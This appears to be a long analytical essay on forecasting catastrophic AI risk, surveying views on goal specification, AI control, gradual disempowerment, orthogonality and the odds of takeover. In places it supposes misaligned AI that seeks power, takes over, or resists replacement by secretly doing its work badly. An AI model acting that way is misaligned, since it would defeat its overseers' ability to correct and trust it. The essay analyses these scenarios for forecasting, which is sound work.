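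Whether AI can do long tasks alone is therefore a fairly direct test of the hot mess hypothesis. A takeover would be a very long task with many chances to go wrong, which is a reason to think an incoherent AI would fail at it. But if AI becomes able to do other long tasks alone, such as developing a drug or running a business, forecasters can no longer rely on incoherence to prevent a takeover. They may still hope that the AI is coherent only when pursuing what people asked for.

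### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the main obstacles to AI's success lie outside the AI. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Electricity and the internet are also normal technologies in their sense, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations in control throughout.

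In their account, a new AI method has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Someone invents the method, someone builds a useful product with it, and individuals and firms choose to use the product. Then organisations, laws and habits have to change before people get the full benefit. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and smarter AI removes only some of those limits.

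Safety is one limit on how quickly AI is adopted. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help to a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor think that errors like this are hard to catch in complex models, and that hospitals and regulators are right to move slowly.

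Another limit is that AI often has to learn by doing. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced data that improved the driving further, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, like the fact about anaesthetists that the hospital AI lacked, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

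Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained much only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Generative AI has spread quickly by some measures, and 40% of American adults were using it in August 2024. But most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now two years old and may not reflect how much people use AI today, but they are still evidence that access and use can differ greatly.

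Some readers came to view the essay more favourably later in 2025 because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was strange. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they expect slow effects even if AI's capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. Test scores therefore can't refute it either. A large and sudden change in how much work organisations hand over to AI would be better evidence against it.

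Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams and have simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, doubts that humans are near the limit at either task, since evolution never selected people for success in forecasting contests. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they weren't making a claim about biology, since people get better as their tools do. They also think much of the uncertainty about an election would remain regardless of computing power.

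*AI 2027* differs from the normal-technology view mainly in where progress happens. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the two, contrasts a superintelligence developed in relative isolation in a laboratory with progress that depends on constant feedback from real use. In the laboratory scenario, AI that improves its own design could soon be far ahead of everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because an AI would still face drug trials and reluctant regulators, however much it improved its own design. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement. They also think they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, so a forecaster who is unsure which view is right shouldn't just assume an outcome halfway between them.

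The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay's claims about slow diffusion and speed limits, and its dismissal of superintelligence. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, argues more narrowly that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't mean they will be continuous with those of past technologies. The logic seems right. Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but that time is useful only if they can tell what they need to respond to.

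#### Control without the right goals

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety doesn't require goals to be easy to set, though their essay may seem to assume they are because its AI remains an obedient tool. They argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They are confident that it will be hard for AI to achieve anything people oppose, so they aren't very concerned if its goals are wrong.

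Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety mostly because they think people can control AI systems, even misaligned ones. Evidence of misaligned models therefore doesn't refute their view, though it could undermine one that relies on good training. But their forecast depends more on control than that of someone who also thinks training usually works. The AI Futures Project disputes that control is enough without alignment.

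Narayanan and Kapoor note that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so readers can accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees that AI's effects on jobs have been slow so far, but he worries about cyberattacks, biological weapons, and dangerous abilities that developers don't expect.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to Thompson and concede that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because a criminal with a new AI tool doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. They think the danger depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They expect AI-assisted hacking to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they don't expect a smooth transition.

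Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and recover from them. Programs that search for security flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and defenders benefited greatly because they had the same programs and better access to their own systems than attackers did. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not an AI gave the advice. But Kapoor and Narayanan also describe the US government as bad at this kind of coordination, so a forecaster could agree with them about what would help and still expect serious harm.

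### Benign automation

Goals that are easy both to set and to achieve lead to benign automation. Aaronson and Barak describe a fairly restrained version, which they call "Futurama." In it, AI does many experts' jobs for a small fraction of the cost, and on the whole it reduces poverty and makes healthcare and education easier to get. People still treat AI as a tool and feel no more inferior to it than to a car that can outrun them.

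Some AI systems in Futurama are so complex that their makers have to treat them as possible adversaries and limit the damage they could do. But Aaronson and Barak attribute the vast majority of failures to human negligence or malice. So a forecaster can expect AI to be capable and well-behaved and still worry about the people using it.

The better AI is at following instructions, the more useful it is to people who want to do harm. A terrorist might ask it for help with a weapon. A government might use it to watch everyone, and to replace the officials and soldiers it would otherwise have to persuade. Aaronson and Barak point out that oppressed people have always relied on some officials and soldiers to refuse their orders or quietly subvert them. AI that always obeyed would remove that protection. Progress on specification can reduce the risk of AI takeover but increase the risk of tyranny,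 unless the people who decide what AI should obey also restrict what its owners can tell it to do.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the future even if AI did what they asked and nobody meant any harm. Its central idea is that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people, and that AI may end this dependence. One co-author, David Krueger, worries about people handing more and more power to AI.

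When someone buys a cup of coffee, most of the farmers, drivers and baristas who supplied it did so for the money. The customer can pay them because someone pays for the customer's own work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has made up around 60% for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the economy produces what people want mainly because people do most of the work and most of the buying. If AI does the work instead, by default the money no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want.

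People also steer the economy on purpose, for example by going on strike or boycotting a company. These methods weaken for the same reason. A strike is much less of a threat to an employer who can replace the strikers with AI.

Something similar could happen to governments. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and fairly content. If it can fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits, it has little incentive to make sure citizens are represented. It may also have AI tools that give it unprecedented influence over what they think.

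This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that insists on human supervision may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Workers who expect AI to take over a skill have less reason to learn it, which makes replacing them more attractive. Each decision can be sensible for the person making it, and each AI can do exactly what its owner intended. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that setting better goals for individual AI systems is not enough to solve the problem, and they don't think anyone has a concrete, plausible plan for solving it.

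In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich through investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy does, while vast computing projects serve no human purpose. In the more severe version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

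Grace doubted that AI systems would gain much power while companies owned them and kept the money the systems earned. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that owning AI systems may not mean controlling them. AI might work too fast and on too large a scale for its owners to supervise, and some systems might effectively own themselves. This weakens Grace's objection but doesn't refute it, because shareholders who can't follow every decision can still collect the profits and spend them on things people want.

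Kulveit and colleagues expect that even if people noticed what was happening, they would find it difficult to resist, because economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another. For example, if voters tried to protect human jobs, companies that profit from AI could spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying and on changing voters' minds.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this underestimates people. He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. They show a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas new technologies have usually provoked organised interests, political conflict and changes of direction. He also stresses that people act on what they expect. Customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by rushing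 to withdraw their money, and people who expect AI to make them powerless might likewise act long before it does.

If Jedlička is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but that isn't entirely reassuring. He thinks the anticipation of advanced AI could itself cause the most consequential disruptions, including major social conflict. Whether resistance lowers the overall risk depends on whether it takes the form of, say, an election that leads to a new tax on AI profits or a war between countries that fear falling behind.

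The economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument can be tested. If AI came to do most cognitive work while wages kept their usual share of national income, the mechanism would not be working as they describe. If that share fell sharply but governments kept responding to voters, the economic step would be right but the political step would be in doubt. The absence of mass unemployment so far isn't much evidence either way, because the argument is about AI that can replace people in almost all kinds of work.

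Gradual disempowerment also complicates catastrophe estimates. It could happen without any misaligned AI, and without AI taking control against human wishes, because people may willingly approve every step. Estimates that count permanent human disempowerment should include it. Estimates that count only extinction should exclude cases where people survive in comfort but have no influence, and estimates that cover only misaligned AI may leave out gradual disempowerment entirely.

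### Five possible worlds

Aaronson and Barak's *Five Worlds of AI* largely overlaps with the four combinations of belief. Its format comes from a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, which described five possible worlds that depend on the answers to unsolved questions about computation. People already live in one of Impagliazzo's worlds without knowing which, because the worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures. Aaronson and Barak describe extreme cases that also depend on laws and choices, and the real future could be a mixture of them or could move from one to another.

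| World | Beliefs about AI's goals | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Hard to achieve, and either easy or hard to set | AI stays too costly or too restricted to transform society |
| Futurama | Easy to set, or easy enough with safeguards, and easy to achieve | People remain in control and most of them benefit |
| AI-Dystopia | The same as Futurama | Governments, companies or a small elite use AI to dominate everyone else |
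| Singularia | Easy to achieve, with good goals by design or by luck | AI improves itself far beyond human level |
| Paperclipalypse | Hard to set and easy to achieve | AI improves itself far beyond human level |

AI-Dystopia has similar technology to Futurama, but AI expands surveillance, destroys jobs and enriches a tiny elite. Aaronson and Barak think that different people might describe the same future as Futurama or as AI-Dystopia, just as some people today emphasise how many have escaped poverty and others emphasise inequality. To judge which of the two is more likely, a forecaster has to predict who will own AI and what will limit their power. Aaronson and Barak therefore favour antitrust and open-science rules to avoid a dystopia, but these rules would do nothing to stop a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

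Singularia requires AI to advance so far that it no longer needs human data, hardware or energy to get stronger, and acts more like a new species than a tool. In this scenario, AI treats people as a benevolent god might, and gives them unlimited abundance. A forecaster could think that goals are easy to set and AI is very capable without expecting Singularia, because AI might level off at the abilities of a good professional. Singularia also doesn't strictly require goals to be easy to set. Aaronson and Barak allow that AI might turn out kind by accident, as a by-product of its human origins.

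Paperclipalypse is the world in which AI takes over, named after the standard example of an AI that destroys humanity to make as many paperclips as possible. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky objected that such an AI need not have one strange, specific goal. He said it could have thousands of small desires, most of them easily satisfied, as long as some required all the resources within reach. Barak replied that even a very intelligent AI couldn't predict the distant future, so it would have good reason to be cautious and preserve humans in case they proved useful, much as people have learned to preserve other species. This is a reason to expect a tolerable outcome even when an AI's goals are somewhat wrong. It is less reassuring about how people would live, since an AI could preserve humans by confining them, as people do with some species in reserves.

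Two futures discussed earlier don't fit neatly into this scheme. The hot mess hypothesis doesn't match any of the worlds, because AI has limited effects in AI-Fizzle, good or bad, while a hot mess AI might be powerful enough to cause large accidents. Gradual disempowerment resembles AI-Dystopia at first, but even the elite may eventually lose control.

"AI as normal technology" belongs in Futurama because it treats AI as a technology as important as electricity, even if it takes decades to get there. It can be mistaken for AI-Fizzle because Narayanan and Kapoor think AI faces serious obstacles. They disagree with *AI 2027* more about speed and control than about whether AI will eventually matter. "Hard to achieve" can therefore mean either that AI will never transform the world, which is AI-Fizzle, or that it will do so slowly.

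Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities, but users of the forecasting website Metaculus have estimated some in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). In October 2025, the combined forecast from 245 forecasters was 29.9% for Futurama, 26.3% for AI-Dystopia and 18.3% for Singularia, which left 25.5% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together. If the three published figures were the highest, AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse were each between about 7% and 18%.

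The forecast is now a year old, and the question doesn't resolve until 2050, so its accuracy won't be known soon. The forecasters gave the two worlds with similar technology a combined 56.2%, split almost evenly between the good world and the bad one, so even someone who knew exactly how hard AI's goals would be to set and to achieve couldn't say which of the two to expect.

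## Can goals be hard to set for an AI that achieves them easily?

A takeover by misaligned AI requires goals that are hard to set but easy for the AI to achieve. Some critics think goals can't be both, because an AI clever enough to outwit humanity would also be clever enough to do what people meant. If these critics are right, forecasters can rule out such a takeover. If the two properties merely tend not to go together, forecasters should lower their estimates by an amount that depends on how closely the difficulties of setting and achieving goals are linked. Many arguments that the two can't go together support only the weaker claim that they tend not to.

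### Too clever to misunderstand

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker finds it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire human brains and yet cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He thinks intelligence is the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, so engineers could hardly build an intelligent AI without it. In "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell draws on cognitive science to describe human intelligence as closely tied to emotions, desires and common sense, and she doubts that it can be separated from them.

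Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, goes further and argues that the popular disaster scenarios contradict themselves. The nanny is an AI that tries to maximise human happiness and so puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore also recounts an earlier exchange in which Yudkowsky suggested that an AI trained to recognise smiling faces might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Bill Hibbard replied that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

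Loosemore points out that a highly intelligent AI would know its own reasoning could go wrong, because some of its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. If the programmers told it that the dopamine plan came from such an error, the plan would go ahead only if the AI replied "I don't care", which Loosemore interprets as treating its own conclusions as infallible. He expects an AI to notice this contradiction and redesign itself so that many weak constraints guide its behaviour together, as he believes they do in human brains. He concludes in the paper that even the worst-designed AI of this type would make itself safe. His forum version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, says only "(probably) safer".

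The usual answer is that an AI can say "I don't care" without claiming to be infallible. According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply on LessWrong, the AI that Yudkowsky has in mind would believe the programmers and understand that they never wanted the drips. It would carry on because nobody had succeeded in making it want what they wanted. MIRI's research agenda compares this to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. They understand this correctly but don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

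So the contradiction arises only in an AI that is already trying to do what its programmers meant, because it would treat their protest as evidence that its plan is wrong. An AI whose only goal is to maximize dopamine levels would treat the protest as a warning that people may interfere. Pinker's argument has the same problem, since a clever AI will be good at balancing its own conflicting goals, which may not be the ones its programmers intended.

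Loosemore's point about design has held up better than his point about logic. Modern language models aren't built around a list of symbols and rules, and they resemble his web of weak constraints much more than the rigid logical machine he criticised. Such systems may be less likely to push one crude goal to an absurd extreme. But his main examples of the safer design are humans, and some humans have been tyrants. Mitchell's evidence also comes from humans. It is a reason to expect common sense and tolerable values to develop together in an AI that resembles people, but it doesn't show what other minds could be like.

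### The genie knows, but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger gave what became the standard reply in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In his example, someone asks a superintelligent genie to fulfil his values, and the result is a disaster. Bensinger concludes that the genie understood him perfectly but acted on its own values, since it was intelligent enough to understand him and powerful enough to help, and it had no reason to hate him.

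Bensinger argued in 2013 that it is hard to program an AI to do what people mean, because programmers have to set its goal before it can understand them. He expected them to write the goal into a fairly simple "seed" AI, which would then improve itself until it was superintelligent. The superintelligence would know exactly what the programmers meant, but the seed would not, so they would have to give the seed a rough test of what counts as good, without the superintelligence's help. If the test were slightly off, the AI would keep aiming at the wrong thing even as its understanding of people improved.

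Bensinger is right that understanding a goal doesn't make a system adopt it, so a goal that is easy for an AI to achieve can still be hard to set. How much the two difficulties differ in practice depends on whether developers set the goal before or after the AI understands people. Bensinger's programmers set it before. Developers of language models roughly reverse this order. They first train the model on an enormous amount of human writing, then do most of the work of shaping its behaviour. By that stage the model already has a good idea of what people care about, and the developers may be able to use this.

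### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general principle the *orthogonality thesis* in 2012. The thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a point's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other.

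The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind can't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and an AI whose final goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay clever for long. Apart from such cases, the thesis is a claim about what is possible:

for almost every level of intelligence *i* and final goal *g*, an agent with both *i* and *g* could exist.

A forecaster needs to know something else, namely the probability that an AI has goal *g*, given its intelligence and the way people trained it:

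*P*(*g* | *i*, training).

Showing that a capable AI could have harmful goals tells us almost nothing about how likely people are to build one. A programmer could reverse the scoring in a strong chess engine so that it plays brilliantly in order to lose, but people who set out to build a winning engine rarely end up with one like that. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by defending the modest claim that it is possible and then relying on the much stronger claim that it is likely.

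That complaint is fair where it applies. The thesis is a good answer to the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it gives no reason to expect bad ones. It is equally consistent with a superintelligence that has exactly the goals its makers intended. The case for expecting bad goals has to rest on facts about training, such as the jumble of drives that Bensinger describes in his reply to MacAskill.

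### Two kinds of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how the orthogonality thesis is used in the standard case for existential risk. They reconstruct that case from two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think the first premise requires *general* intelligence, which covers everything that human minds can do, while the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, meaning skill at achieving whatever goal one has. They argue that the conclusion doesn't follow if the premises use these different senses of intelligence, and that at least one premise is false if both use the same sense.

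Müller and Cannon consider a superintelligent AI that wants to win at the board game Go. Writers on AI risk readily imagine it working out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why its reasoning would stop there. A general intelligence can think whatever a person can, so it could also think that killing everyone would be bad, or wonder whether winning at Go is worth caring about.

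Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that the AI could have these thoughts. He considers four possibilities from Müller and Cannon: the AI can't reflect on its goals, it can but doesn't, it reflects but never changes them, or it changes them but doesn't act on the new ones. He rules out the first because a superintelligence could certainly reflect, and the last because an AI's goals are by definition what it acts on. He is unsure how often it would reflect. The dispute is mainly about whether reflection would change its goals.

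Suppose an AI that wants to make paperclips wonders whether it ought to preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a standard of "better", and its current standard is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Häggström allows exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it came across, but offer to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> of them if the paperclip maker changed its goal. The paperclip maker would then agree to the change for the sake of the paperclips.

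This reply assumes that no standard outside the AI's own goals could motivate it. Häggström acknowledges this assumption and admits that it makes his reasoning partly circular. The reply would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". A forecaster who gave each claim an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the combination a one in eight chance.

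Even then, the moral truth might not favour human survival. Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality requires turning as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be an inefficient use of that matter.

The ambiguity Müller and Cannon found doesn't show that intelligence must bring good goals. An AI with every human mental ability could think hard about its goal and still keep it. To rule that out, they would need something like the Tall Order, and Häggström is sceptical of it. He put existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%. Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage, though not because of superintelligence.

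A less extreme link between intelligence and goals is also possible. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with suggesting that an AI that revises its goals might settle on one of a limited number of stable ones, depending on the goals it started with. Intelligence would then narrow the range of goals without guaranteeing a good one. Developers would have less freedom to choose an AI's goals, but they might not need to get them exactly right, as long as the starting goals were close enough to an acceptable stable goal.

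### What language models changed

The argument became less abstract when people could talk to a machine that seemed to know right from wrong. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that year Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI should conclude from such models that alignment is easier than it had thought. (Peter Barnett, who wrote with Gillen, is a different person.)

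His claim is about *value identification*, a step between understanding human values and caring about them. To solve it, someone has to produce a function that can evaluate any outcome about as reliably as an ordinary person would. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 generally gives a sensible answer when asked, so programmers could in principle use a model like it to score outcomes for another system. He doesn't say that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

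Matthew Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence that MIRI used to think an AI's goals were hard to set. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the room floods. He called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey had left many other things he cared about out of his instructions. Barnett replies that language models usually do what the user meant. He suspects that MIRI expected AI to understand ordinary language only when it was nearly as capable as people at everything, which would be too late to help. Bensinger has in fact said that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict such good language skills so early.

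Yudkowsky was not persuaded. In the discussion below *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he wrote that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans would approve of. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into what the AI *wants*. Matthew Barnett answered that he had already granted the point about prediction. The two were partly arguing about what MIRI had said years before, which matters little for forecasting.

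A more useful reply from MIRI's side is that a very short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. Nobody thinks this solves alignment, so it is unclear why asking GPT-4 should help. Several people objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the AI making the decision and have access to all of the AI's information. This is a real advantage, but it improves the advice without giving the AI the goal of following it.

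Soares himself replied that a model may know you should call an ambulance if a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but that it is much harder to describe a future that would still be good after a superintelligence had pursued that description as hard as it could. Matthew Barnett thought GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at this harder task too. Soares agreed, but he didn't think ordinary people could do it, at least not directly.

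This dispute matters less if nobody needs such a description. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, without trying to give it long-term goals that would remain good under extreme optimisation. Safe instruction-following can survive more errors. A pessimistic participant in the discussion of Matthew Barnett's post also prefers modest goals, such as *corrigibility*, a willingness to let people correct the AI. But he thinks language models are little help with such goals, because humans don't hold them as values in everyday life. Someone else pointed out that people write about these goals, so a model can at least learn what they are.

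A further comment suggests a way to make the disagreement precise. Let *K*(*V*) be the length of the shortest complete description of human values, *V*. Let *K*(*V* | *W*) be the length of a description that can refer to anything in the AI's model of the world, *W*. Once the model contains a good concept of what people care about, a short pointer to that concept will do, so

*K*(*V* | *W*) is much smaller than *K*(*V*).

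This supports Matthew Barnett's view, because it means a more capable AI is easier to point at the right goal. But the AI has also learned what people approve of when asked and what gets a high score in training. Pointers to those goals become short too, and some may be shorter than the pointer to *V*. The commenter therefore thinks the main question is which of the goals that produce good behaviour is simplest for training to find.

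Language models are good evidence that stating a goal gets easier as AI becomes more capable, but training a system to adopt that goal doesn't necessarily get easier. Forecasters should therefore expect *some* link between capability and good goals, but how strong a link they should expect depends on what models do in experiments as well as on what they know. In a later comment on his own post, Matthew Barnett puts more emphasis on behaviour, writing that language models not only understand instructions but usually carry them out as the user intended.

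### Which generalises further?

In a 2022 essay on what he calls the "sharp left turn", Soares predicts that as AI improves, it will at some point begin to do well in fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects that, at the same time, the good behaviour it learned in training will turn out to be shallow and won't carry over.

Soares explains the asymmetry by arguing that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so an AI that learns them in one field can use them in others. An AI with false beliefs about physics will also find that its machines don't work. An AI with the wrong goal gets no such correction, because its predictions still come true and its machines still work. As in his later book with Yudkowsky, he compares training to evolution, which gave humans minds that could eventually plan a trip to the Moon,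 but not the aim of having as many descendants as possible.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge defends the opposite view in "Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities" (2024). He argues mainly that judging is easier than doing, as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Developers often train an AI with a *reward model* that scores its behaviour, and this can be a small addition to a much larger system, which suggests that scoring is easier than acting. He also argues that it is simpler to be cautious about values. An AI that isn't sure whether an outcome would be good can assume it would be bad, usually with little harm, but no such simple rule helps an AI that doesn't know how to build a bridge. Millidge thinks people, too, seldom get into trouble by mistaking a terrible situation for a good one. Much more often, they can't bring about the situation they want.

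These arguments are partly about different things. Millidge shows that an AI may be able to *recognise* good outcomes in unfamiliar situations before it can bring them about. Soares worries about what the AI will *pursue*, and Bensinger's genie would recognise good outcomes perfectly but might not pursue them. The two views conflict only if training ties what an AI does to its own judgement of what is good. Judging may also be harder than Millidge suggests when a powerful system is looking for mistakes in the judge, just as an honest proof is easier to check than a thousand pages by someone who wants to hide an error.

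Soares's argument also has a gap. He shows that the pressures that spread an AI's abilities to new fields don't also spread its good goals. But an AI that already had the intended goal would have a reason to protect it as its abilities grew, just as Häggström's paperclip maker resists changes to its goal. Soares therefore needs to assume that the AI doesn't have the intended goal when its abilities jump. The CoinRun agent, which kept its skill but ran past the coin, is a small example of what he predicts, but it is weak evidence about language models because it had no representation of what people wanted from it.

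So neither of them shows that the difficulty of setting goals and the difficulty of achieving them must rise and fall together, or that they must diverge. Each describes a tendency, and how likely a forecaster thinks takeover is depends a good deal on which is stronger in systems more capable than today's.

### Would an AI trust its successor?

Fast scenarios usually involve AI that repeatedly builds better AI. But if it is hard to give an AI the intended goal, a misaligned AI has the same problem as its makers when it builds a successor. The successor might have a different goal and be strong enough to displace it. The legal scholar Peter Salib argued in "AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve" (2024) that a capable AI might avoid improving itself for this reason.

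A calculation like the earlier one for takeover shows when it would. Suppose the AI can achieve results worth *C* without a successor. A successor with the same goal would achieve *S*, and one with a different goal would achieve nothing the first AI cares about. If *q* is the probability that the successor shares its goal, building one is worthwhile only if

*q* > *C*/*S*.

A successor ten times as effective is worth building if *q* is above 10%, so a single large step can be a good gamble even for an AI that is bad at alignment. A long series of steps is much less attractive. If each generation has a 90% chance of keeping the previous one's goal, the original goal has about a 35% chance of lasting ten generations (0.9<sup>10</sup>). At 50% per generation, the chance is about 0.1%.

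A forecaster who thinks goals are very hard to set should therefore be a little more doubtful that AI will rapidly improve itself, and so a little more doubtful that it will find takeover easy. This makes the dangerous combination less likely but doesn't rule it out. The AI may be better at alignment research than people are, or have a goal that is simpler to pass on. It can also run more copies of itself, which would start with the same goal. And an AI that could already overpower humanity wouldn't need a successor at all.

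The AI may not have a choice, because a company that wants a better model will train one even if the current model objects. To resist, the AI would have to refuse to help or do the work badly without anyone noticing. If it expects its developers to replace it soon with a model that has different goals, it also has less to gain by waiting. This lowers the value of staying within the rules in the earlier inequality for takeover, so the AI might attempt a takeover with a smaller chance of success.

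## How do the two beliefs combine into a probability of catastrophe?

The simplest way to turn beliefs about setting and achieving goals into a probability of takeover is to multiply three numbers:

*P* = *C* × *S* × *A*.

*C* is the chance that someone builds AI that pursues goals and is capable enough to be dangerous. *S* is the chance that this AI, once built, is misaligned and seeks power. *A* is the chance that such an AI succeeds in taking power. Specification difficulty mostly affects *S*, and the difficulty of opposed achievement mostly affects *A*. The difficulty of assisted achievement affects *C*, because an AI that can't manage complicated work even with people's help is unlikely to overpower them.

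*P* covers only takeover by misaligned AI. A forecaster who also worries about dictators using obedient AI, or about gradual disempowerment, has to add probability for those outcomes.

### Four imaginary forecasters

Suppose four forecasters all put *C* at 0.8, but each holds a different combination of beliefs about *S* (0.1 or 0.8) and *A* (0.05 or 0.8). These invented numbers give each combination a probability of takeover.

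| | Achieving goals is easy for AI (*A* = 0.8) | Achieving goals is hard for AI (*A* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals are hard to set (*S* = 0.8)** | 51.2% | 3.2% |
| **Goals are easy to set (*S* = 0.1)** | 6.4% | 0.4% |

The highest figure is 128 times the lowest, even though all four forecasters agree about how likely powerful AI is. Disagreement about *S* accounts for a factor of 8, and disagreement about *A* for a factor of 16.

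Suppose new experiments convince everyone that powerful AI will probably be misaligned and seek power, so the two forecasters in the bottom row raise *S* from 0.1 to 0.8. Both of their estimates of catastrophe increase eightfold. The estimate from the forecaster who thinks takeover is easy rises by about 45 percentage points, from 6.4% to 51.2%, while the estimate from the one who thinks it is hard rises by less than 3 points, from 0.4% to 3.2%.

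The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so a forecaster who puts *A* at 0.05 will put the probability of catastrophe at 5% or less, however likely they think AI is to have harmful goals. Narayanan and Kapoor's view limits the probability in a similar way, because they think people can control even misaligned AI.

### When the beliefs are linked

The formula is exact only if *A* is the chance of success for an AI that is *already* misaligned and seeking power. An estimate of how likely powerful AI in general would be to win a conflict with humanity can be used for *A* only if an AI's chance of winning does not depend on whether it is misaligned and seeking power.

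Take powerful AI for granted, and suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to its being misaligned and power-seeking, and 0.5 to its being able to overpower humanity. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.25. If they always occur together, it is 0.5, and if they never do, it is 0. For any two probabilities *s* and *a*, the chance of both lies between

max(0, *s* + *a* − 1) and min(*s*, *a*).

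So a forecaster can answer both questions carefully and still leave the probability of takeover wide open.

The speed of AI progress could link the two. If progress is fast, developers have less time to get an AI's goals right, and everyone else has less time to prepare defences. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that both probabilities are 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. Each still averages 0.5, but the chance of both is now (0.64 + 0.04)/2, or 0.34.

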